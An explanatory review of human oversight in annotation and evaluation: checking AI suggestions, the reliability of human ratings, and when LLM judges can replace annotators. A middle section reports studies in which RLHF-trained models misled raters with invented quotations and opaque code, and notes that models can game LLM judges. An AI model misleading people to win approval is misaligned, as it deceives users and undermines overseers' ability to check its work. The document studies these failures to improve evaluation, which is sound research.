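Asking people to record their own answer before they see the suggestion prevents anchoring, but it gives up most of the time that pre-annotation could save. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) that collecting people's views first in fact-checking would add almost nothing to accuracy if the developer could already automate the cases on which the AI was confident. Asking people first is more useful when the developer needs independent opinions, as in a test set or a study of disagreement.

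A developer can measure how well a reviewer is checking by mixing known mistakes, which Mitchell and colleagues call "canaries", into the suggestions and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of threats into X-rays. The method needs a fair number of planted mistakes, since a reviewer who catches 15 of 50 could have a true catch rate from about 19% to 44%. The planted mistakes also have to resemble the real ones. On the emissions task, a developer who planted only misspelled numbers would have measured a catch rate of 82% and not noticed that people missed most errors about the rules. On subjective tasks, it is hard to plant a mistake that everyone would agree is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance.

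They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. These address tiredness and loss of skill, whereas planted errors can only detect them. If annotators rotate to working without suggestions for part of each week, the developer also gets a steady supply of unassisted labels and can see how far the assisted ones have drifted from them. But rotation won't help someone who never knew the rule or the slur.

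Reviewing only the suggestions the model is unsure about means less checking. Suppose a model makes 1,000 suggestions. It is confident about 800, of which 16 are wrong, and unsure about 200, of which 84 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors and spoils 1% of correct labels leaves 79 errors after checking everything, but only 76 after checking just the uncertain 200. If the lighter workload allows the reviewer to catch 60%, about 51 errors remain.

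The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports this approach. Participants judged whether statements were true, with help from GPT-4o. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, but they also overrode it too often, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the rest to people. Showing people the AI's prediction on those cases made no detectable difference. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the researchers estimate that the best mix would still send some statements to people but would barely beat full automation. The participants were not professional fact-checkers, who might contribute more.

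Like uncertainty sampling, selective review misses mistakes the model makes with high confidence, such as the coded slur. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies how many expert evaluations a company needs to release as many AI answers as possible while limiting their error rate. A developer should at least have people check a random sample of the cases where the model is confident, preferably without showing them its answer.

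### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah, which began in October 2026, allows an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne, with physician review planned in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) and the company runs for twelve months. The company can't change its safety protocol without written approval signed by all the parties, so it can't reduce the checking on its own.

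In the second stage, physicians read prescriptions after they are issued instead of approving them first, so they can no longer stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. They can only limit the harm and help prevent the next mistake.

The reported stages also depend on the number of patients, and a clean record over 100 patients means little unless the physicians are good at spotting errors. If they catch every error, the true error rate is probably below 3%, but if they catch only 30% of errors, it could be nearly 10%. Planting some known errors among the prescriptions awaiting approval would help the state find out which figure is closer.

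## How reliable is human judgement as the standard for testing models?

Human judgement is a good enough standard for testing a model when raters can tell right answers from wrong ones and the test has enough items. Many published tests don't include enough information to check either condition. Raters also tend to prefer longer answers, and some well-known test sets contain many wrong gold labels. These problems matter more as models improve, because the gaps between leading models shrink and their remaining mistakes become harder to see.

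### What published evaluations leave out

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, examined how language researchers report human evaluations of longer texts, such as summaries, stories and chatbot replies. They started with 9,172 papers from five conference series between 2023 and 2025. A keyword search and a majority vote among three language models narrowed these to 1,891 papers that seemed to use human evaluation. The team then sampled 356 papers from 2024 and 2025, found that 72 didn't qualify, and coded the other 284 by hand.

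Five coders answered 37 questions about each paper. Twenty of the questions covered details that a reader needs to judge or repeat the evaluation, and a paper got credit for any mention of a detail. Mei and colleagues expected most papers to report 15 or 16 of the 20, but the median was seven.

| Detail | Papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities the raters judged, such as accuracy | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
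| Number of raters | 77% |
| Anything about who the raters were | 71% |
| Instructions to raters | about 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Where the researchers recruited raters | 35% |
| Raters' pay | 29% |
| Standard errors or confidence intervals | 9% |

No paper used a power analysis, which calculates how many ratings a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. Among papers that described who rated the answers, 13% used their own authors as raters, who may recognise their system's answers and want them to score well.

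These figures describe what papers report, so some teams may have trained their raters carefully without mentioning it. The coding is also somewhat uncertain. Mei and colleagues measured agreement between coders on only five papers, and found 81% agreement on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Their template paragraph for good reporting gives 73% and 0.54 for the same questions. But errors of this size could not explain why so few papers report any measure of uncertainty.

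Leaving out the instructions given to raters is a serious omission because readers can't know what raters judged from the name of a quality alone. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, traced how later papers used SummEval, a set of human ratings of summaries. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored "fluency" from 1 to 5, according to whether the sentences were grammatical and well written. Researchers who later compared LLM judges with these ratings used scales such as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. One paper included its own definition of fluency, and another gave none.

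Human evaluation is also becoming less common in this field. Mei and colleagues' counts, obtained with language-model filters, imply that 61% of papers on long texts used human evaluation in 2023 and 43% did in 2025. Some of the remaining human ratings are now used to check LLM judges, so a weak set of ratings can affect every later test that relies on the judge.

### How many items and raters a test needs

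Suppose raters score a chatbot's answers from 0 to 1, and a different group of K raters scores each of N items. The variance of the chatbot's average score is:

Var = (item variance / N) + (rater variance / NK)

Item variance measures how much the average score people would give differs from answer to answer. Rater variance measures how much individual ratings of the same answer differ. The table assumes an item variance of 0.04 and a rater variance of 0.16, which would fit a chatbot whose answers get a "yes" from raters about 72% of the time. It shows three ways to allocate 1,000 ratings. The last column gives the standard error of the "yes" share for a single answer that 60% of people approve.

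| Design | Standard error of the average score | Standard error for one divided item |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 1 rating each | 0.014 | no usable estimate |
| 200 items, 5 ratings each | 0.019 | 0.22 |
| 50 items, 20 ratings each | 0.031 | 0.11 |

Rating 1,000 items once each gives the most precise average, because each new rating samples a new item. But it can't show how opinion divides on each item. An approval rate of 72% could mean that 72% of the answers please everyone and the rest please nobody, or that every answer pleases 72% of people. The developer should fix the bad answers in the first case, but has to decide whom to please in the second. Only repeated ratings of the same items can distinguish these cases, and even five ratings per item give only a rough picture of any one item.

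Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that one label per item is also best for finding the more accurate of two yes-or-no classifiers, provided the budget is large enough. For example, suppose each label is correct with probability q and the classifiers' true accuracies differ by ε. With one label per item, the expected gap on the test is (2q − 1)ε. Taking the majority of three labels multiplies this gap by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Spending the same money on three times as many items divides the random error by √3, or about 1.73, so it helps more.

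The theorem assumes that each item has a correct answer, that annotators choose that answer more than half the time, and that new items are cheap. Its conclusion can be wrong if the annotators' mistakes favour the worse classifier. The second assumption is false for a coded slur that most annotators don't recognise, although collecting more labels from the same people wouldn't help either.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They simulated one model that answered as the human population did and another with some noise added, then counted how many ratings a test needed to tell them apart. For each of five datasets, at least one scoring method needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, almost always with more than ten per item. Scores that compared the full spread of opinion gained most from more ratings per item. The simulated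 models also gave as many answers per item as the people did, so part of the benefit may come from having more model answers.

The two results are compatible because they concern different goals. Dorner and Hardt ask which classifier is more often right, while Pandita and colleagues mostly ask which model better reproduces people's range of answers. The number of ratings needed also depends on the dataset. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the minimum ranged from 200 to 10,000 across seven datasets, using the same measure of error and the same simulated gap.

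As in comparisons between groups of annotators, these calculations understate the standard error when the same people rate many items. If differences in strictness account for 0.03 of the rater variance of 0.16, and the same five raters score all 200 items, the standard error rises from 0.019 to about 0.08. This matters most when researchers compare scores from different studies. If the same raters score two models side by side, most of the effect of their strictness cancels out.

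In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a dataset of toxic comments that raters had labelled in batches of 20. When their simulation treated the ratings of each comment as unrelated to the others, 500 were enough to detect a difference in accuracy. When it kept each batch with its raters, the test needed 2,500.

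Most published tests are much smaller. In the papers Mei and colleagues coded, the median was 170 items and three raters. If all three rate every item, the variances above imply that a test can reliably detect a gap between two models only if it is at least about seven to nine percentage points, even without differences in strictness. A smaller measured gap may well be due to chance.

A pilot study can help researchers choose the number of raters. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawings, starts from the reliability of a single rating, ρ, and uses a standard formula for the reliability of an average of k ratings:

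reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In an earlier set of drawings, ρ was 0.39 for creativity, so five ratings per drawing would be enough for a reliability of 0.75. The PainterBench pilot covered only 30 drawings, so its designers used the lower end of its range of estimates and collected 12 ratings per drawing. Ranking several models can require many more people. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) compared speech generators in Indian languages and found that rankings became stable only with 100 to 200 raters. Beyond a certain point, adding sentences reduced the uncertainty in the scores but barely changed the rankings.

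### What sways raters apart from quality

Adding raters won't correct a preference they all share. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the feature most strongly linked to high ratings was length. An answer one standard deviation longer than average received 5.56 more rating points, compared with 3.69 for an equivalent increase in relevance to the prompt. Lists and headings raised ratings by 1.93 points, and refusals or disclaimers lowered them by 2.14. The accompanying survey of what people wanted from a chatbot had no question about length.

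The analysis compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for which model wrote them, so the result doesn't just mean that better models write more. But longer answers may also contain more useful information. To separate length from content, researchers could give raters the same answer with and without padding. Adjusting scores for length instead would penalise answers that are long for good reason.

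*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested how well people could judge whether a chatbot's answers were correct. They did better with medium-length answers than with short ones, but long answers brought no comparable benefit. Whether an answer was correct mattered more than its length. People accepted correct answers about 71% to 81% of the time, depending on length, but were much less likely to recognise wrong answers as wrong.

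Raters can also mistake the appearance of careful work for quality. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites 2023 studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or wordy.

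Flattery probably sways people who rate answers to their own prompts more than it sways outsiders, so a test based on users' votes may reward flattery more than one based on hired raters. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends scoring empathy, politeness, praise and unsupported endorsement separately, so that answers don't lose marks for kindness. It also recommends hiding which model wrote each answer.

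Raters may not notice errors in their own ratings. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people chose between two texts, and the researcher secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. This is a reason not to rely on raters to correct their own records, but it doesn't mean their original choices were random, since people may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked.

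### When training rewards approval

A model trained on human approval may learn whatever sways the raters. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They trained both with rewards that imitated human judgement, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, 35 experienced readers saw the model's choice and argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it. Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but it made people approve the models' answers more often. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted.

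| Task | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | +6.0 | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% / 47.9% |

The reading model learned to support wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests people tried. With the task-specific reward model, raters' overall error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than random guessing.

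Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passages at all. As a result, the model answering the questions could hardly learn to give correct answers and could earn rewards mainly by sounding convincing.

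The researchers repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying flat. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems.

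The 2024 experiment is therefore good evidence that persuasive wrong answers can fool people, but poor evidence of how often normal training produces such answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in released products that learned from users' feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that a model trained with RLHF received the top satisfaction rating for more than 80% of its answers, while using more empty rhetoric, evasive wording and unverified claims on one set of tasks. These figures do not show how many people were misled.

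### Wrong answers in the answer key

Tests with gold labels avoid some of these problems because nobody has to rate each new answer. But the labels came from people or automatic rules, and some are wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues, which showed that such errors are common in test sets and can change which model looks best.

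Random labelling errors mostly make differences between models harder to detect. On a yes-or-no test with 10% of its labels wrong at random, a true gap of one percentage point shrinks to 0.8 on average, but the better model still tends to come first. The order can reverse when one model has learned the same mistakes that appear in the test labels.

Some models seem to score well on RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents that models sort by type, partly by reproducing its wrong labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) estimates that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, yet one reported score is 98.8%. If the test portion has the same error rate, a perfect classifier would score only 89.5%. A model that scores 98.8% would have to reproduce at least about 89% of the wrong labels, and its true accuracy would be at most 90.7%.

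A model can learn labelling mistakes from the training data. About 35% of RVL-CDIP's test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data, and if the test page is mislabelled, the near-duplicate may well have the same wrong label. Most of the documents also have an identification code from the lawsuit they came from, and a classifier that uses only these codes is 69% accurate.

The ranking of leading models can be unreliable even when they share few errors with the test. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out that the best systems for identifying a word's meaning in a sentence are now within a point of each other. A few percent of wrong labels can therefore determine which system comes first.

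Auditors can look for wrong labels in a test by checking where models disagree with them, much as OpenAI did with its training data. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions where at least half of the models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the gold label. An automated check of 998 flagged questions against published sources found that the gold label was wrong in 238 cases and right in 653. Replacing the gold labels on these questions with the models' shared answer would therefore have introduced more errors than it removed.

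Automated audits also miss errors. For *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a human annotator and automated judges checked the labels in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they are difficult for image classifiers. The judges missed almost all the wrong labels that the annotator found. Accepting the judges' corrections raised the best model's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points and left the ranking of 103 models almost unchanged, but because the judges missed so many errors, these small changes don't show that the labels are sound.

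Some errors spread from one test to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in later tests built from it, sometimes in many generated variants. It also found cases where an automatic rule had marked the worse of two answers as better, or where two answers were too close to rank. Near-ties may do little harm in training, where they average out over many examples, but a test scores each one as if it showed which model is better.

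### When the model knows more than the rater

When raters lack the expertise to check answers, their ratings depend largely on presentation. Suppose exactly one of two chatbots is right on each of 50 questions. Chatbot X is right on 30 and chatbot Y on 20, but Y always writes better. A rater who can check every answer will prefer X on 30 questions. A rater who can check the answers to only a fifth of the questions, and otherwise picks the better-written answer, will prefer X on about six and Y on about 44.

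Hiring specialists helps only if the question they are asked has a definite answer. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional annotation team classified 90 research questions using the abstracts of scientific papers. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.17. The study doesn't show whether the team was right, and two sets of labels aren't enough to tell whether expertise or confusing categories caused the disagreement. The paper recommends fewer categories, criteria written as checkable conditions, and a minimum level of human agreement before anyone scores a model against the labels.

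More time helps when raters could find the answer if they had longer to look. In the reading experiment, raters had three minutes for passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, which most people need around a quarter of an hour to read. The gold answers came from people without a time limit. Extra time is less useful to raters who don't know what to look for. The programming students spent slightly longer on the later programs, an average of 558 seconds, up from 540, and still made more mistakes.

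Tools also help raters only to a limited extent. The students could run the programs, but in a pilot study they wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, while the dataset's own checks averaged 34. A ready-made set of difficult tests would probably have helped them more than another ten minutes. AI assistants that criticise an answer or break it into parts with the rater might also help, but Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tried them on subtle, misleading errors.

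Tasks with checkable answers, such as programs that must pass tests, largely remove the rater's taste from the score. They are the best option where they exist, but the checks can be incomplete. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites research in which extra tests exposed incorrect programs that a popular coding benchmark had accepted. It also cites evidence that many fixes that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software problems, behave differently from the reference solution.

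For work that only a specialist can judge, a small expert test is better than a large lay one. Suppose lay raters approve 70% of 1,000 answers, but only 55% are correct. The lay estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, but it is 15 points too high. If specialists check a random 200 of the answers, the standard error rises to about 3.5 points, but their estimate will be centred on the correct 55%.

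## Can AI models replace human annotators?

AI models can replace human annotators on some tasks, including some that call for judgement, but success on one task does not reliably predict success on another. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The best model was an acceptable substitute for one member of a human panel on 16 of the datasets, and no model was on the other four.

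### How an LLM judge works

To set up an LLM judge, a developer writes a prompt that contains the item, the criterion and the permitted answers. For toxic comments, the prompt might define "toxic", quote the comment and ask for a yes or no. A judge of chatbot answers can score one answer at a time, choose between two or rank a list, with or without a reference answer. It can also explain its verdict or suggest improvements.

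Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish three uses for LLM judges: measuring a model's performance, improving a model (for example, by supplying rewards during training), and building datasets. A labelling model is therefore a kind of LLM judge, and developers can validate it in the same way, by collecting human labels for a sample of items and comparing the model's labels with them.

### Why the majority label is a weak test

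Developers usually report how often an AI judge matches the majority label. To show how good the judge is, that score has to be compared with how often a typical annotator matches the majority of the other annotators. A judge that matches the majority on 75% of comments is poor if a typical annotator does so on 95%, but better than a person if a typical annotator manages only 70%.

A majority or median label averages out individual annotators' slips, so it is easier to match than one person's label. Comparing a judge's agreement with that label to the annotators' agreement with each other therefore favours the judge. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) found this problem in tests of judges on software tasks. In one dataset, nine students had rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The model Mistral Large had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 with the students'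 median rating, while the students' alpha with each other was 0.23, so the model seemed better than a person. But when the researchers compared each student with the median of the other eight, the figure was 0.40, higher than the model's.

Looking only at disputed items gives the model another false advantage. Researchers pick these items because the annotators disagreed on them, so the annotators' agreement is bound to be low, while the model's labels play no part in the selection. On the most disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo appeared to beat the human raters by 0.43 on the alpha scale. He and colleagues then replaced the model's rating with a held-out human rating and used the other two human ratings to decide which summaries were disputed. The held-out rating also had an apparent advantage, of 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python.

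### Swapping the model into the panel

A better test is whether the model agrees with a panel about as well as one of the panel's own members does. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes leaving out one annotator at a time and checking whether the model or that annotator matches more of the others. Suppose two annotators and the model call a comment toxic, and a third annotator calls it harmless. When the third is left out, the model matches both remaining annotators and the third matches neither, so the model wins. When either of the first two is left out, the model and that annotator each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

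One test of whether a model can replace human annotators compares it with each annotator separately. It calculates ρ_f, the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the annotator, and ρ_h, the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. The model beats the annotator if ρ_f is significantly greater than ρ_h − ε, where ε is an allowance for the model being cheaper. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. The test requires at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

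It also needs the same people to label every item, according to Omar and colleagues, which rules out many crowdsourced datasets. Their own test works with any three labels per item:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, R_h.
2. Replace one of the three labels for each item, chosen at random, with the model's label. Calculate alpha again, R_m.
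3. Repeat this 300 times. The model passes if the following holds at least 95% of the time:

R_m > R_h − 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

The model may therefore increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If the human panel's alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's can fall to 0.56. If the human panel's is 0.90, the mixed panel's can fall only to 0.89.

People matched the known correct labels for one set of photographs 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

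The table shows some results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that passed most often. The agreement figures are from when it was prompted to reason step by step. The last column shows whether it passed with at least one prompting method.

| Dataset | Alpha, people only | Alpha with the model | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.79 | Yes |
| ConvAbuse (abuse of chatbots) | 0.72 | 0.73 | Yes |
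| SummEval (quality of summaries) | 0.60 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Scruples (moral judgements of anecdotes) | 0.38 | 0.45 | Yes |
| MultiPref (preferences between answers) | 0.28 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.57 | No |
| Flickr8k (captions of photographs) | 0.87 | 0.82 | No |
| Persuasion | 0.31 | 0.06 | No |

The fourth failure was on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Human agreement did not reliably predict the outcome, since two of the tasks on which people agreed most were ones that no model passed.

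Of the 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed with the step-by-step prompt and 95 passed with each model's best prompting method. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because a model with up to five attempts has more chances to pass by luck.

A pass also means little if people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only for tasks where alpha is at least 0.2. People's preferences between AI-generated videos had an alpha of 0.04, so a model that passes there may be reproducing only noise. A failure doesn't prove that the model is worse than a person, because the sample may have been too small to show that it is good enough.

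### Do models side with some annotators more than others?

A model that agrees with a panel of annotators on average may still agree more with some members than with others. Two studies appear to disagree about whether models favour particular demographic groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) found no substantial bias towards any group. How much the annotators disagreed about an item predicted the models' agreement with them far better than gender, race or education did. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) found that models with no information about annotators best reproduce the judgements of White, college-educated people.

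The table compares the two studies, which overlap because both use the POPQUORN ratings of offensiveness and politeness. The second study's results by task are for the 12 instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow requests.

| | Brown and colleagues | Occhipinti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23 open-weight models |
| Other tasks | Toxicity (two datasets) | Intimacy of tweets |
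| Measure | Whether the model gives the same label as an individual | How close the model's spread of answers is to a group's |
| Race, offensiveness | Closer to white annotators | Closer to White than Black annotators in 9 of 12 models |
| Race, politeness | Closer to white annotators | Closer to White than Black annotators in all 12 |
| Education, offensiveness | Closer to people without a degree | Closest to people with high school or less in 9 of 12 |
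| Education, politeness | Closer to people with a degree | Closest to people with a college degree in all 12 |

The two studies largely agree on the data they share, even about education, where the direction of the lean reverses between tasks. In the second study, the overall lean towards college-educated people is an average over three tasks. The instruction-tuned models show it consistently only for politeness, but the 11 base models, which have learned only to continue text, show it on every task.

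The studies differ on how large and how general the lean is. Brown and colleagues measure it as the probability that a model sides with one group, where 0.5 means no lean, and found values between 0.46 and 0.55. In one of their toxicity datasets, the models agreed more with non-white annotators. Those annotators were volunteers from an opt-in website, whereas POPQUORN's resembled the US population, so "non-white" may describe different people in the two datasets. For instruction-tuned models, Occhipinti and colleagues report an average gap between White and Black annotators equivalent to about a fifth of a step on the five-point scale. They warn that the size of the gap partly reflects how many annotators each group had.

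The agreement among so many models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all compared with the same people, and only 65 of the annotators in POPQUORN's offensiveness data are non-white. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* by giving each annotator a baseline, as a comparison between groups should. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings were still 0.22 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from white annotators', and Claude's were 0.19 points further. The lean toward white annotators' ratings in POPQUORN therefore seems real but small, and nobody has shown that it holds for annotation in general.

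Disagreement among annotators matters partly because it limits how many of them a model's label can match. If they split evenly over a comment, no single label can match more than half, whatever the model's biases. This limit can hide a bias that matters only on disputed comments.

### Telling a model to answer as someone else

Developers can try to correct a model's bias by giving it a profile, such as "you are Black" or "you are a woman aged 35 to 39". Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether this brings the model's answers closer to those of people who fit the profile. For instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero, but it varied by group. Profiles brought the models' answers closer to those of White people, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education, but further from those of Black people, Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees.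 The largest shift away for any single characteristic was from Black annotators, and most of the harm was in judgements of offensiveness.

The main reason is that the models exaggerated differences between groups. Black annotators rated comments about 0.2 points more offensive than average on the five-point scale, but a Black profile raised the models' ratings by about 0.3. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female profile raised the models' ratings by about 0.16. Asian annotators rated politeness lower than average, but an Asian profile raised the models' ratings.

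These models already tended to rate comments as too offensive, so any profile that raised their ratings made them less accurate. Some of the harm therefore comes from a general miscalibration, which a developer could correct, and not only from stereotypes. But a faithful female profile would have barely changed the ratings. Base models rated comments more like each group when given its profile, so the researchers suspect that instruction tuning is the cause.

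A related criticism is that profiles give all members of a group the same opinion. One comment in the data mocked politicians who want to restrict what women do with their bodies. Of four women who rated it, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. Given a female profile, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". Brown and colleagues cite earlier research in which models with profiles produced political opinions that varied much less than the real population's.

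Giorgi and colleagues also found that when models with profiles labelled hate speech, their biases differed significantly from those of the people they were meant to imitate. Some of the changes that profiles make to labels may have nothing to do with identity. Schäfer and colleagues gave models irrelevant details, such as a house number and a star sign, and found that these sometimes changed the labels more than demographic details did, though in no consistent direction. Anyone who uses profiles should therefore also test the effect of irrelevant details.

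Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) counter in *From Fallback to Frontline* that a model can predict a group's average opinion better than a member of that group can, because its answers vary less. Suppose members' ratings have a standard deviation of one point around their group's average. One random member will typically miss the average by about a point, so a model that is always half a point too high does better. The average of five members is slightly better still, typically missing by 0.45 points. The argument works for averages, but it gives no reason to expect the model to reproduce the range of opinion or to notice an insult that only a few members would recognise.

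Developers can also run the replacement test separately for each demographic group. Omar and colleagues did this with DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the panels came from all the annotators, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of the 13 groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

### The measurement critique

Chehbouni and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers had adopted LLM judges before establishing that they were valid or reliable. They questioned four assumptions: that LLM judges can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, can be used at scale, and are cheap.

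Researchers usually defend using AI models as judges by showing that the models' scores correlate with people's. But if the people rating had vague instructions, matching their ratings doesn't show that a model measures the right thing. Models sometimes use a different definition of a criterion from the one in the prompt, or confuse one quality, such as fluency, with another, such as relevance. The order of two answers can change which one a model rates higher. Models' explanations often sound convincing, but few researchers have checked whether they reflect how the model reached its verdict.

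Using judges at scale can make these faults worse. Judges tend to favour answers from models in their own family, so a developer who trains and tests a chatbot with related judges may mistake this preference for an improvement in the chatbot. Some safety judges also respond to superficial features. In one study the paper cites, small wording changes led judges to classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless.

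The critique compares LLM judges with Amazon Mechanical Turk, which researchers also welcomed as cheap and scalable before problems with data quality and the treatment of workers became clear. It also raises the environmental harm of running large models and annotators' loss of income.

Other work answers parts of this critique. The replacement tests address the complaint about simple correlations by comparing the judge with a real alternative, another annotator. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) offers a framework for items with several correct ratings, and finds that how researchers collect the ratings affects whether the validation can be trusted. Human raters have some of the same faults, including a preference for long answers, so a judge's faults alone are not a reason to prefer people.

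Two strong objections remain. No test based on human labels can detect a mistake that the model and the annotators share, as Omar and colleagues acknowledge. And a model judge that passes such a test on ordinary answers may fail once developers train another model to score well with it, because training tends to produce whatever answers the judge wrongly rewards. A developer who uses a judge in training therefore needs new human ratings of the trained model's answers.

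### Correcting the model with a human sample

Developers don't have to choose between people and models. In one mixed design, a model labels everything, people label a random sample, and the developer uses the differences to correct the overall result. Omar and colleagues cite several methods of this kind, one of which is called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate of an average is:

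estimate = (1/N) Σ f_i + (1/n) Σ (y_j − f_j)

The first part is the average of the model's labels, f, over all N items. The second part is the average difference between the human label, y, and the model's label over the n sampled items.

Suppose a website has 100,000 comments and a model labels 12% of them toxic. People then label 1,000 of those comments, chosen at random. They find 60 toxic comments that the model missed and 30 harmless ones that it flagged. In this sample, the model undercounts toxic comments by (60 − 30) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the whole website is 15%.

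The variance of the estimate is roughly:

Var(f) / N + Var(y − f) / n

Here the standard error is about 0.95 percentage points, compared with 1.13 from the 1,000 human labels alone. Although the model labeled 91% of the sample correctly, it improved precision only as much as about 400 extra human labels would have. If it had missed 15 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 5, the improvement would have matched about 5,000 extra labels. If it had mislabeled more than roughly 13% of comments, this simple correction would have been less precise than the human labels alone. The developer can avoid that by giving the model's labels less weight.

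The correction works under certain conditions:

- The sample must be random and come from the same collection of items. Last year's comments can't correct this year's estimate if the slang has changed.
- The developer must not have used the sampled labels to train the model or choose its prompt, since the model would then look more accurate than it is.
- The model must label the sample in exactly the same way as everything else.
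- The human labels must measure what the developer wants to know. If most annotators miss a coded slur, the corrected estimate will miss it too.

The correction also applies only to the overall figure. The model's mistakes on the other 99,000 comments remain, which matters if the website plans to delete toxic comments.

Another mixed design aims to fix individual labels. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose a method in which one model labels every item, a second estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and people review the most suspicious labels. They found that a different model was usually better than GPT-4o itself at spotting GPT-4o's mistakes. On most of their six datasets, models trained on the resulting labels came within 2% of those trained entirely on human labels, while saving up to 90% of the human work. The method assumes that the human label is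 correct, which is a safer assumption for pictures of cars than for tweets labelled for irony.

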